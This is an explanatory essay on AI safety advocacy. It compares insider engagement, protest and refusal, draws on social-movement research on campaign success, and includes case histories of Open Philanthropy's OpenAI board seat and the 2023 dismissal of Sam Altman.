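# Institutional engagement versus protest and refusal in AI safety advocacy

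## Who engages, who protests and who refuses

AI safety advocates try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by influencing the companies that build it and the governments that could restrain them. They mainly fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it, and that it could then disempower or kill everyone. The more pessimistic advocates are, the more they tend to demand. Some would settle for compulsory testing and disclosure. Others want a pause in training more capable models, or a conditional pause, in which each leading company promises to halt if the others do. The most pessimistic want a permanent international ban.

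A related group of critics, usually called the AI ethics camp, focuses on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring and face-recognition systems, mass surveillance and environmental damage from data centres. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, some of them think that talk of extinction distracts from these harms and from who should answer for them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent figure in this camp, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Some ethics scholars decline industry jobs and grants, or refuse to use AI tools at all.

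For most of its history, the AI safety movement worked out of public view. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the movement's members took research jobs at frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, often called labs), posts in government, or places at think tanks from which they could lobby for caution. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, most people who heard about AI catastrophe took it for science fiction, so protests would have drawn few people. The problem was also technical and attracted technical people, who "tend to not like protesting", as one protest organiser put it. The article credits insiders with testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act, but notes that politicians quickly began to undo such gains.

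The public phase began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to force a pause if the companies would not stop. No leading company stopped, but the letter introduced the demand to people who had never heard it, and many supported it. Within a week, the polling firm YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of American adults favoured a pause, depending on the wording, while a repeat by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent. That May, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports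 that the group's name came from the letter. The Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. Also in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement on extinction risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the statement, which did not require him to halt anything.

### Tactics and targets

Engagement means seeking change by working with or within an institution that makes decisions about AI, such as a company, a regulator, a legislature or a standards body. Protest is public collective action that presses a demand on such an institution from outside. Refusal means withholding labour, custom, consent or participation, with or without a demand. An engineer who joins a company's safety team is engaging, a crowd demonstrating outside its offices is protesting, and an engineer who resigns or a customer who cancels a subscription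 is refusing. Activists have an older pair of terms, the "inside game" for working within the system they want to change and the "outside game" for working from outside it. Refusal fits neither term well, since someone who quits silently has left the inside game without joining the outside one.

Engagement, protest and refusal are actions toward a particular target rather than types of advocate, so a group can keep its distance from AI companies and still work closely with legislators. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, holds no demonstrations. Its staff run advertising campaigns, once flying a blimp over an international AI summit, and have persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on extinction risk. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* therefore classes the group's strategy as an inside game. Yet its staff also attack the established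 AI safety field with some relish, particularly its main funder, Coefficient Giving.

Some activists both protest and lobby. In April 2026, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was on her way to Washington to prepare for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and for meetings with members of Congress on the same trip. PauseAI's members held their first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later they demonstrated in thirteen countries, and TIME (2024) reported that they were by then addressing governments.

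Stop the AI Race, founded by the activist Michaël Trazzi, has kept protesting but shifted its demands from AI companies to governments. In March 2026 its marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI and asked the chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). For another march, Trazzi announced a route ending at San Francisco's City Hall, where he wanted the mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city (*Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*). In November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI again, calling for the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence. One protester told the news agency AFP that if Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if the United States alone slows down, China does (published in Greek by enikos.gr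 as *«Stop The AI Race»*).

A protest's location doesn't reliably show whom it is addressed to. In October 2026 about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's building as part of a walkout across 50 American cities, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that they were demanding legislation from Congress.

The table places the main groups by what they mostly do and whom they mostly address.

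| Group | Main tactic | Main target | Central demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff in companies | Engagement: research and argument at work | Their employers | More resources for safety, stronger safeguards |
| METR | Engagement: testing models from outside | Frontier AI companies | Access to models, evidence of what they can do |
| Center for AI Safety | Engagement and public statements | Officials, experts, the public | Priority for catastrophic risk, regulation |
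| ControlAI | Engagement: lobbying and advertising | Legislators | Binding limits on superintelligence |
| MIRI | Engagement and public persuasion | Governments | An international treaty |
| PauseAI | Lawful protest, some lobbying | Governments and companies | A global pause |
| PauseAI US | Lawful protest and lobbying | Congress and companies | A global pause |
| Stop AI | Protest, including illegal blockades | Companies, lately City Hall | A permanent international ban |
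| Stop the AI Race | Protest: marches | Companies, San Francisco, the US and China | A conditional pause, a treaty |
| Pull the Plug | Protest, including disruption | The British government and the industry | Citizens' assemblies on AI |
| AI ethics scholars who refuse | Refusal of jobs, money or tools | Companies and universities | Often none; otherwise an end to present harms |

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. It needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model, so that testing requires engagement. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent years on the mathematics of making AI safe. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now argue that nobody should build superintelligence, and in May 2026 the institute proposed a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

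Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the newest group, Pull the Plug, in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how AI should develop. The group is mainly concerned with the harms of existing products, which puts it closer to the ethics camp than to PauseAI. Pull the Plug and PauseAI nevertheless jointly organised a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch counts the march as a success in bringing together historically opposed interests.

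### The split over illegal action

PauseAI's leaders chose to protest only within the law. Volunteers for PauseAI US sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and break no laws, and PauseAI counts property damage as violence. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, has described its typical protest as people standing in one place and perhaps voicing a message, while everyone else gets to work unhindered.

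Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted more than that. They met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), bonded over the idea of civil resistance. Reichstadter had climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's ruling on abortion. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* records that PauseAI and No AGI, the informal forerunner of Stop AI, rallied together early in 2024. PauseAI's leaders later refused to allow people to be chained to OpenAI's doors to block the exits, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

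Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after a split from PauseAI over discipline. Its members took their methods from Gene Sharp's 1973 catalogue of nonviolent action, which includes sit-ins and seeking imprisonment. They have since blockaded OpenAI's offices, gone to court for it, and heckled other AI safety advocates at their conferences. Kirchner's colleagues say that in November 2025 he renounced nonviolence and hit a fellow organiser who had refused him access to the group's money. Stop AI expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, and Kirchner vanished. Reichstadter had already gone. UnHerd reports that he left amid internal disputes, but Stop AI says it removed both founders. The group's current leaders insist on nonviolence. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, has begun to turn her attention from the companies to the city's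 legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", she said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

A similar quarrel has since arisen between PauseAI and its new allies. Pull the Plug's members interrupt industry dinners and conferences. In a Guardian report of October 2026, which circulated as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, Fournes called direct action in the style of the climate movement's road blockades "extremely counterproductive" because it lets the companies present their opponents as criminals.

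### The case for the outside game, and the reply

Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild-animal welfare, set out her case for protest in 2023. She argued that while the public dismissed AI risk, only work from the inside had any prospect of success. The public stopped dismissing it after ChatGPT, but in her view the field carried on as before, using only half of the methods open to it. She cited a poll from that August in which 82 per cent of American adults wanted AI to go slowly and the same share did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

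Elmore drew on animal advocacy to argue that outside pressure helps the people who work with companies from the inside. The Humane League negotiates welfare pledges with food companies, but it also holds protests, and more radical activists in the same field enter factory farms at night and film what they find. Companies sign the pledges because the alternative is worse. AI companies, she argued, faced no such threat. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, relied on their goodwill for access to their models, whereas under enough public pressure the companies might beg to be tested. She also thought that the public is baffled when people help to build a technology they call dangerous, and may conclude that they are insincere. She thought a pause made a good slogan because it is hard to misunderstand and puts the burden of proof on the developers. She conceded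 that one political party might adopt the slogan and so ruin it for the other. She also conceded that if researchers kept improving their algorithms during a pause in large training runs, the first large run afterwards could bring a sudden and dangerous jump.

Much of this argument rests on the animal analogy, which is not a close one. A food company can change how its suppliers keep hens and still sell eggs, but a frontier AI company that pauses temporarily gives up what its investors are paying for, so it would take far more pressure to make it pause. The polls are also less impressive than they look, since people may favour a pause but vote on the price of petrol. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (December 2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point, noting that large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast but that the issue is not yet extremely important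 to them.

The standard reply to Elmore is that hostility would make safety advocates lose access to companies and officials. Companies let outside researchers test their models, and officials take advice from safety experts, because they consider these people reasonable. They may stop if others in the same movement shout abuse at them. Elmore said she had heard this fear many times. A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* had watched a video of protesters chanting that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were reckless, and found it "juvenile and unserious" and unlikely to build the relationships that the work requires. The policy writer Anton Leicht also worries that a mass movement would be hard to control, would give careful organisations the reputation of its cranks, and would end up demanding the wrong policies.

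On access, Elmore answered that animal advocates seem to manage both engagement and protest. The Good Food Institute welcomes an investment by the meat producer Tyson in a cultivated-meat startup while the Humane League campaigns against Tyson, and no one appears to hold either group's approach against the other. *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), by the AI researcher Katja Grace, addresses control. Grace thinks her colleagues picture the public as a wild god that it would be reckless to wake. She thinks the danger of rousing the public is small compared with the danger of regulating too little.

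In November 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander made a sharper version of this reply. He attacked what he called SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that safety-minded staff should quit and safety-minded companies should stop, whatever their rivals do. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports work towards a global pause but doubts that it will come. Without a pause, Alexander reasons, survival depends on having careful people in the leading companies, and a campaign to get them out leaves fewer of them there. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, writing as vitalik (2026) in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the fallback plan is in practice a politer version of the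 accelerationists' plan, in which the builders consider themselves the good guys and so think they should build it first. The two sides disagree largely about how likely a global pause is and how much good a careful insider can do without one, and neither has firm evidence for its estimates.

Elmore's complaint is a less accurate description of the field than it was. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety researchers were trying to reach a mass audience through viral videos and a documentary, and 80,000 Hours now urges readers who cannot change jobs to press their governments. Few in the field have done much more than talk. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. That week, a 22-year-old was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic.

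People who argue about engagement, protest and refusal tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether a method gets results, such as a company holding back a model or a legislature passing a law. The second is whether it strengthens the position of the companies and officials who already make the decisions. The answers can differ for the same campaign. A safety team may win a real safeguard that also makes its employer look trustworthy enough to escape regulation, while a boycott may deny a company that reputation without changing anything it does.

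## How to tell whether a campaign worked

A campaigner who wins a meeting with a chief executive and one who wins a change in the law may both report success, so we need to define success before comparing their methods. The sociologist William Gamson's influential definition, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), applies two tests to groups that challenge a more powerful opponent. A group passes the test of acceptance if its opponents come to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" (quoted in Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). It passes the test of new advantages if the people it campaigns for gain anything during the campaign or in its aftermath.

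The two tests yield four possible results. Suppose an organisation asks an AI company to let outsiders test its models before release. If the company negotiates with the organisation and opens its models to testing, that is a full response. If it gives the organisation's director a seat on an advisory council but keeps releasing untested models, that is co-optation, or acceptance without new advantages. If it brings in outside testers but never answers the organisation's letters, that is preemption, or new advantages without acceptance. If the organisation gets neither recognition nor testing, Gamson calls the result collapse.

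Advocates who work with institutions are more exposed to co-optation, which is acceptance without new advantages, because they are often accepted from the day they sign a contract and can mistake that for progress. Protesters can more easily end up with preemption, which is new advantages without acceptance, and then they struggle to show that they contributed to the change. For anyone who fears that AI could cause human extinction, acceptance matters only as a means to new advantages.

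### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson applied his tests to 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945, which he drew at random from a list of hundreds. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that 49 per cent of them won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and centralised groups did better than those that split into factions. His most famous finding was that groups that used violence or other unruly tactics tended to succeed, while groups that suffered violence tended to fail.

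Later writers often shortened this to "violence works", and Gamson objected in *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981). At most fifteen of his groups, fewer than 30 per cent, had any violent clashes, and violence was a central strategy for only one or two. Groups that fought back did slightly better than average, while those that were attacked and did not fight back all failed. Gamson thought that groups turned to violence because they were already making progress and had become confident and impatient. If he was right, approaching success may have caused some of the violence, rather than violence causing the success.

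Other sociologists reanalysed Gamson's data, which he had published in full. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed several factors at once statistically and found that violence added little to the prediction of success. Groups that tried to replace or destroy an established group usually failed, and groups with many strong allies did better than groups that fought alone. Giugni reports that Jack Goldstone, in 1980, found no effect of organisation or tactics at all and argued that the groups' successes depended on broad national crises. Gamson disputed this, and two later teams that reanalysed the data largely sided with him. Fifty-three cases, many of them trade unions, are too few to settle the matter. Studies of strikes don't settle it either, because violence was associated with failure in the United States and Italy but with success in France.

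The finding about aims has held up better than the finding about tactics, but it is hard to apply to AI. OpenAI would see a permanent ban on superintelligence as an attempt to close its main line of business, while Congress would see it as an ordinary bill. The same demand may therefore be less likely to succeed with a company than with a legislature.

Disruption is broader than violence, since a peaceful sit-in can stop an office from working. Fuller concludes from several studies that disruption helps when a target has ignored milder methods, but can waste resources and alienate allies when the target is already friendly. One of these studies covered organisations of homeless people. Some succeeded through disruption in cities where they had allies on the council, and others succeeded without it in cities that already had a homelessness agency. Tactics made no difference for groups that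 had both council allies and an agency.

### What it costs to refuse and what it costs to agree

Gamson's approach starts from the challengers, while the political scientist Joseph Luders starts from their targets. He distinguishes a target's disruption cost, which is what it will lose if the campaign continues, from its concession cost, which is what it would lose by granting the demand. A target tends to concede when the disruption cost is larger. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, a chapter of his book on the American civil rights movement, Luders (2012) uses these costs to explain how local campaigns won concessions in the South although most white people there opposed them.

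Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* sets out the four responses that Luders predicts. A target accommodates the movement if its disruption cost is high and its concession cost is low, and resists if the reverse is true. If both costs are high, the target wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both are low, it follows local custom.

An example with invented figures shows how protest and negotiation can combine. Campaigners ask a company to hold back each new model for eight weeks while outsiders test it. Each week of delay would cost the company $7 million in sales, and the testing would take up $4 million of staff time, so conceding would cost 8 × 7 + 4 = $60 million. Refusing would cost only $10 million in bad publicity. Then protests begin, customers cancel subscriptions and some engineers turn down job offers, which raises the cost of refusing to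 $40 million, still less than the cost of conceding. Meanwhile, a negotiator proposes that the testers start on an early version of the model while the company runs its own checks. This shortens the delay to two weeks but requires a secure workspace for the testers, which costs $7 million. Conceding would now cost 2 × 7 + 4 + 7 = $25 million, less than the $40 million cost of refusing.

| Invented figures | Original demand (costs $60m to grant) | Negotiator's proposal (costs $25m to grant) |
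|---|---|---|
| No protest (refusal costs $10m) | Company refuses | Company refuses |
| Protest (refusal costs $40m) | Company refuses, perhaps with token concessions | Company agrees |

Neither the protesters nor the negotiator would have achieved anything alone, so each could truthfully say afterwards that nothing would have happened without them. The negotiator may also have given up some safety, since two weeks of testing may miss a danger that eight weeks would reveal.

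Only disruption costs that a concession would remove should count. If the protesters have announced that they will stay until the company closes, agreeing to tests saves it nothing. The terms of a demand can also lower the cost of meeting it. A conditional pause, for example, costs each company less than pausing alone would, because its rivals stop too.

Luders's account has trouble explaining targets who care about more than their losses. Turner and De Fazio applied it to Northern Ireland in 1968, where a civil rights movement demanded fair housing and equal votes for the Catholic minority. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, stood to lose heavily whether he conceded or resisted, so the account predicts that he would waver. Instead he resisted throughout, even after it lost him his post, and continued for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that Luders left out ideology and emotion.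 An AI executive who is convinced that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe may be equally hard to move. The account also risks circularity, because one can always infer afterwards that whatever a target did must have been the less damaging course. Luders guarded against this with interviews and internal documents, but AI companies publish few internal documents.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

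The research on Gamson's groups and on civil rights does not cover AI. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two academic studies and the news. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept only cases in which identifiable challengers took concrete action and put a specific demand to an identifiable target, which excluded manifestos, scholarly critiques and online arguments. They kept collecting until they learned nothing new from further cases, and finished with 43. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coder and checker disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found more evidence.

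The targets mostly pushed back, in six ways:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about fares, was a separate legal entity.
- They denied or played down the harm. A vice-president of an American eating-disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot.
- They restricted the avenues for a challenge. The face-recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York.
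- They justified the algorithm. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called a formula for grading British school-leavers "robust".
- They avoided scrutiny. Idaho called its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets a trade secret.
- They conceded a little, or delayed. Amazon appealed against a French fine for intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers, and carried on with the practice in the meantime.

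Pi and colleagues trace the course of these disputes to five factors. The first four are whether the harm is tangible and traceable to somebody, whether the challengers form a visible coalition, whether they frame a single grievance as part of a wider pattern, and whether anyone can enforce a decision. The fifth, which is close to Luders's comparison of costs, is what the institution would lose by changing and whether it has a workable alternative. Strength in one factor does not make up for the absence of another. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion because a court could enforce copyright law. European regulators fined Clearview tens of millions of euros, but the company has no office in Europe and has mostly not paid.

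The study sorts outcomes into four levels. An individual may get compensation or restitution; an institution may repair or abandon the system; a policy or a whole service may change; or the dispute may produce little or nothing, or remain unresolved. The levels need not come in order. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s before any of the families suing it had won. A victory can also take years to put into practice. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its formula, a court held the state in contempt in 2025 for failing to do so, and the replacement was still unfinished in 2026.

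The fastest wins had an obvious harm, an obvious culprit and an easy alternative. When the British formula marked down nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, ministers dropped it within days and used teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues contrast such wins with three other cases: the campaigns against a face-recognition system in the São Paulo metro and Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government, and the 2023 pause letter. All three had coalitions and publicity, but the harms were still to come, so there was little urgency and people could dispute who would be to blame. The demands also threatened something central to each target: an investment in public security, a binding contract, and the commercial direction of an industry. For such cases, Pi and colleagues recommend that campaigners first collect evidence and win procedural safeguards, and demand withdrawal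 later.

This is discouraging for AI safety advocates, whose main concern is a harm that has not happened yet and whose main demand goes to the core of the business. But San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, before the technology had spread, so a campaign against a future harm can win when the target gives up little. Voters weakened the city's oversight of police surveillance five years later. Only two of the 43 cases, the pause letter and a hunger strike outside Anthropic, concern the dangers of advanced AI as such. The researchers code both as producing a symbolic outcome or none, although they credit the letter with stirring debate about regulation.

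The share of wins among these cases is not a reliable success rate. The researchers chose cases for variety, and one of the studies they drew on concerned algorithms that were on their way to being abandoned, which probably tilts the collection towards successes. They also left out co-design, consultation and other cooperative methods, and relied on public sources. If a company quietly corrected a fault after an employee raised it, the case would not appear. The study can therefore suggest why some open challenges fail, but it cannot show whether engagement would have done better.

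### What would have happened anyway

A campaign caused a change only if the change would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. Protesters tend to claim changes that were coming anyway. For example, a company may have been planning a safeguard for months before protesters demanded it. Protesters may also choose targets that are already weakening, just as Gamson's violent groups may have fought because they were winning. Fuller gives the example of American attitudes to gender, which changed during the feminist movement of the 1970s, when more women were also taking paid work.

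Insiders have the opposite difficulty, because their best results are disasters that don't happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety team cuts the chance of a catastrophe in a given year from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That would be an enormous achievement, but 98 times in 100 there would have been no catastrophe either way, so a team that did nothing would usually have the same record. If a company releases a dangerous model despite its safety team's efforts, the team can say the release would otherwise have been worse. Someone else might also have taken the job and raised the same objections.

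Private records can help show whether a campaign influenced a decision. In October 1968, Irish television filmed police in Derry attacking civil rights marchers with batons. A month later, according to the minutes that Turner and De Fazio read, a British minister told Northern Irish ministers in Downing Street that the coverage had created strong feeling in Britain for equal votes. Within three weeks, Northern Ireland's prime minister announced reforms, though they left out universal suffrage in local elections. The minutes show that the people deciding on reforms were told about the public reaction, but they don't prove that the reforms would never have come without the protest. For a safety team, the equivalent records would be a dated release plan, the team's objection and the altered plan.

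Companies seldom publish such papers, and their public explanations are a poor substitute. Executives have reason to credit their own safety staff rather than a blockade, because admitting that a blockade changed their minds would invite another. Without the papers, the most convincing sign that a campaign worked is that a company publicly commits to one course, then changes it under pressure while similar companies under no pressure carry on as before. Even this evidence is weaker when the companies copy one another.

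### Who ends up with more power

A campaign can win new advantages and still leave its opponent stronger. At the Downing Street meeting, Craig proposed moving the important functions of local councils to the Northern Irish government, in which he served, and leaving the councils with matters like street lighting and refuse collection. He would deal with the question of who could vote for the councils afterwards. If he had got his way and the movement had then won its equal vote, Catholics would have gained a say in councils that decided very little.

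To test whether a campaign reinforced existing power, one can compare who had decision rights, information, money and legitimacy before and after it. A decision right is the authority to settle a question, such as whether to release a model. Legitimacy is other people's belief that someone ought to have that authority. The table applies the test to an agreement that lets outsiders examine a company's models.

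| | The company gains if | Outsiders gain if |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | it alone decides what to do about the results | testers or a regulator can stop a release |
| Information | it learns from the tests and forbids publication | testers can publish what they find |
| Money | the agreement attracts customers and investors | it pays for the tests but cannot cut off the testers' funding |
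| Legitimacy | officials accept the tests as a reason not to legislate | the results give officials grounds to legislate |

Decision rights deserve the most weight. A company that keeps all of them can usually withdraw the information and money it has provided, whereas a regulator with the legal power to stop a release can demand both. Results can be mixed, and weighing them takes common sense because legitimacy and money can't be measured in the same unit.

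Refusal needs the same scrutiny. A boycott may move customers' money to a less careful rival. Someone who resigns from a safety team gives up access to information and whatever influence the job carried, but the resignation may also reduce the company's legitimacy if people outside hear of it and believe the reasons. If an AI company is richer after a campaign than before, that is weak evidence that the campaign failed, because the leading companies have been growing fast whatever their critics do. Evaluators have to compare the company's money and authority with what it would have had without the campaign, which again nobody can observe.

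## Taking jobs and board seats in AI companies

Many AI safety advocates have joined or funded the companies whose work they fear. They reason that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not they take part, and that the builders should include people who will object to the dangerous parts. This approach takes several steps, and each depends on something that other people can withhold.

1. They get in, by taking a job or by giving money in return for a board seat. The company has to want their skills or their money.
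2. They learn what the company is planning. Executives have to tell them, and tell them the truth.
3. They gain enough standing that colleagues listen to them. This takes time and usually a senior ally.
4. They steer research towards safety, for which they need staff and compute, meaning processing power.
5. They influence internal rules and decisions about releasing models. They need a fixed place in the procedure, early enough to matter.
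6. In theory they can veto a release or dismiss the chief executive. They need the legal authority, and they also need the staff and investors to stay after they have used it.

### Founding a company to make AI safe

Some advocates founded AI companies. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis. Hassabis has said that it might be best to stop improving AI systems for a while as they approach superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Elon Musk and other entrepreneurs pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 so that it could work as a nonprofit, free of commercial pressure. A group of its safety researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more cautious alternative.

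Founders start with more formal power than any later recruit, but these founders all needed outside money. Legg and Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and then answered to the management of an ordinary for-profit corporation. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Investors in a further round that year stipulated that their $6.6 billion would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', though its board decides how to weigh them. OpenAI had meanwhile dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing.

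Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters when they took the company public in November 2026. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. However, the founders helped to choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to refer a dangerous release to the board. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. That conclusion fits OpenAI's history well, but it may be too sweeping for Anthropic, whose trustees have had little time to show what they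 would do.

### The 30-million-dollar seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from this partnership than from the work the grant funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The funder also hoped that its ties to a leading laboratory would make AI risk a more respectable subject.

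Karnofsky had only one vote on the board, so he had to rely on persuasion. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, who had reread correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that influence on a board is hard to prove. Open Philanthropy had intended to ask at its reviews whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The largest change during the three years was the creation of the for-profit subsidiary, which made OpenAI more commercial.

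The blogger Ben Hoffman thought the influence ran the other way from the start. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was getting something else, the endorsement of a prominent safety funder. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. Such ties help an advocate get a hearing, but they also make it harder to break publicly over a disagreement.

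Critics of the grant also suspect that it helped OpenAI to grow. The commenter thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it, and that OpenAI would have raised its next money sooner instead. A sceptic in the same discussion compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors. On those figures, a $30 million grant gives a laboratory with no other money a 26 per cent chance of a breakthrough, but it raises the chance only from about 95 to 96 per cent for a laboratory that can already afford 300 draws. OpenAI had its founders' pledges, so the grant probably did little to speed it up. The grant also gave Karnofsky little leverage, since Altman could have managed without the money. The commenter recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly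 invitation to join in, with "no worries if not".

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and they dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The directors had been short of information for some time. One of them, Helen Toner, testified in 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026). Another, Tasha McCauley, said that the nonprofit structure worked only if managers kept the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts" about what Altman was telling them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief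 scientist, had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Newsday reports that he confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". All three had voted for the dismissal, and they testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who owns a rival company. The jury never ruled on the substance because it found that Musk had sued too late.

The directors could fire Altman, but they did not control the staff and money that OpenAI depended on. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered to employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. If they had left, the board would have governed a company with almost no staff, while the same people built the same models elsewhere without a nonprofit in control. The directors also had little support among employees. McCauley testified that they heard reports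 of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telephoning staff to say that there had been "an evil coup". The directors gave hardly any public explanation beyond the remark about candour.

An independent review later found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust rather than from concerns about safety. The episode therefore does not prove that the staff would have rebelled if the directors had blocked a dangerous model. The staff might have accepted a specific, well-documented warning more readily than the unexplained removal of a popular boss. But the directors lost their seats after using their strongest power, which could discourage later directors from using it. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that the nonprofit's new directors push harder for investor returns and that there is little chance of another such dismissal.

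OpenAI's written safeguards have nevertheless grown stronger. Under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Catherine Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation holds this power through a special class of share and would keep it even if it sold its 26 per cent stake. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Bracy was among the campaigners who had pressed the state to intervene, so the safety advocates inside OpenAI owe some of their formal power to people outside it.

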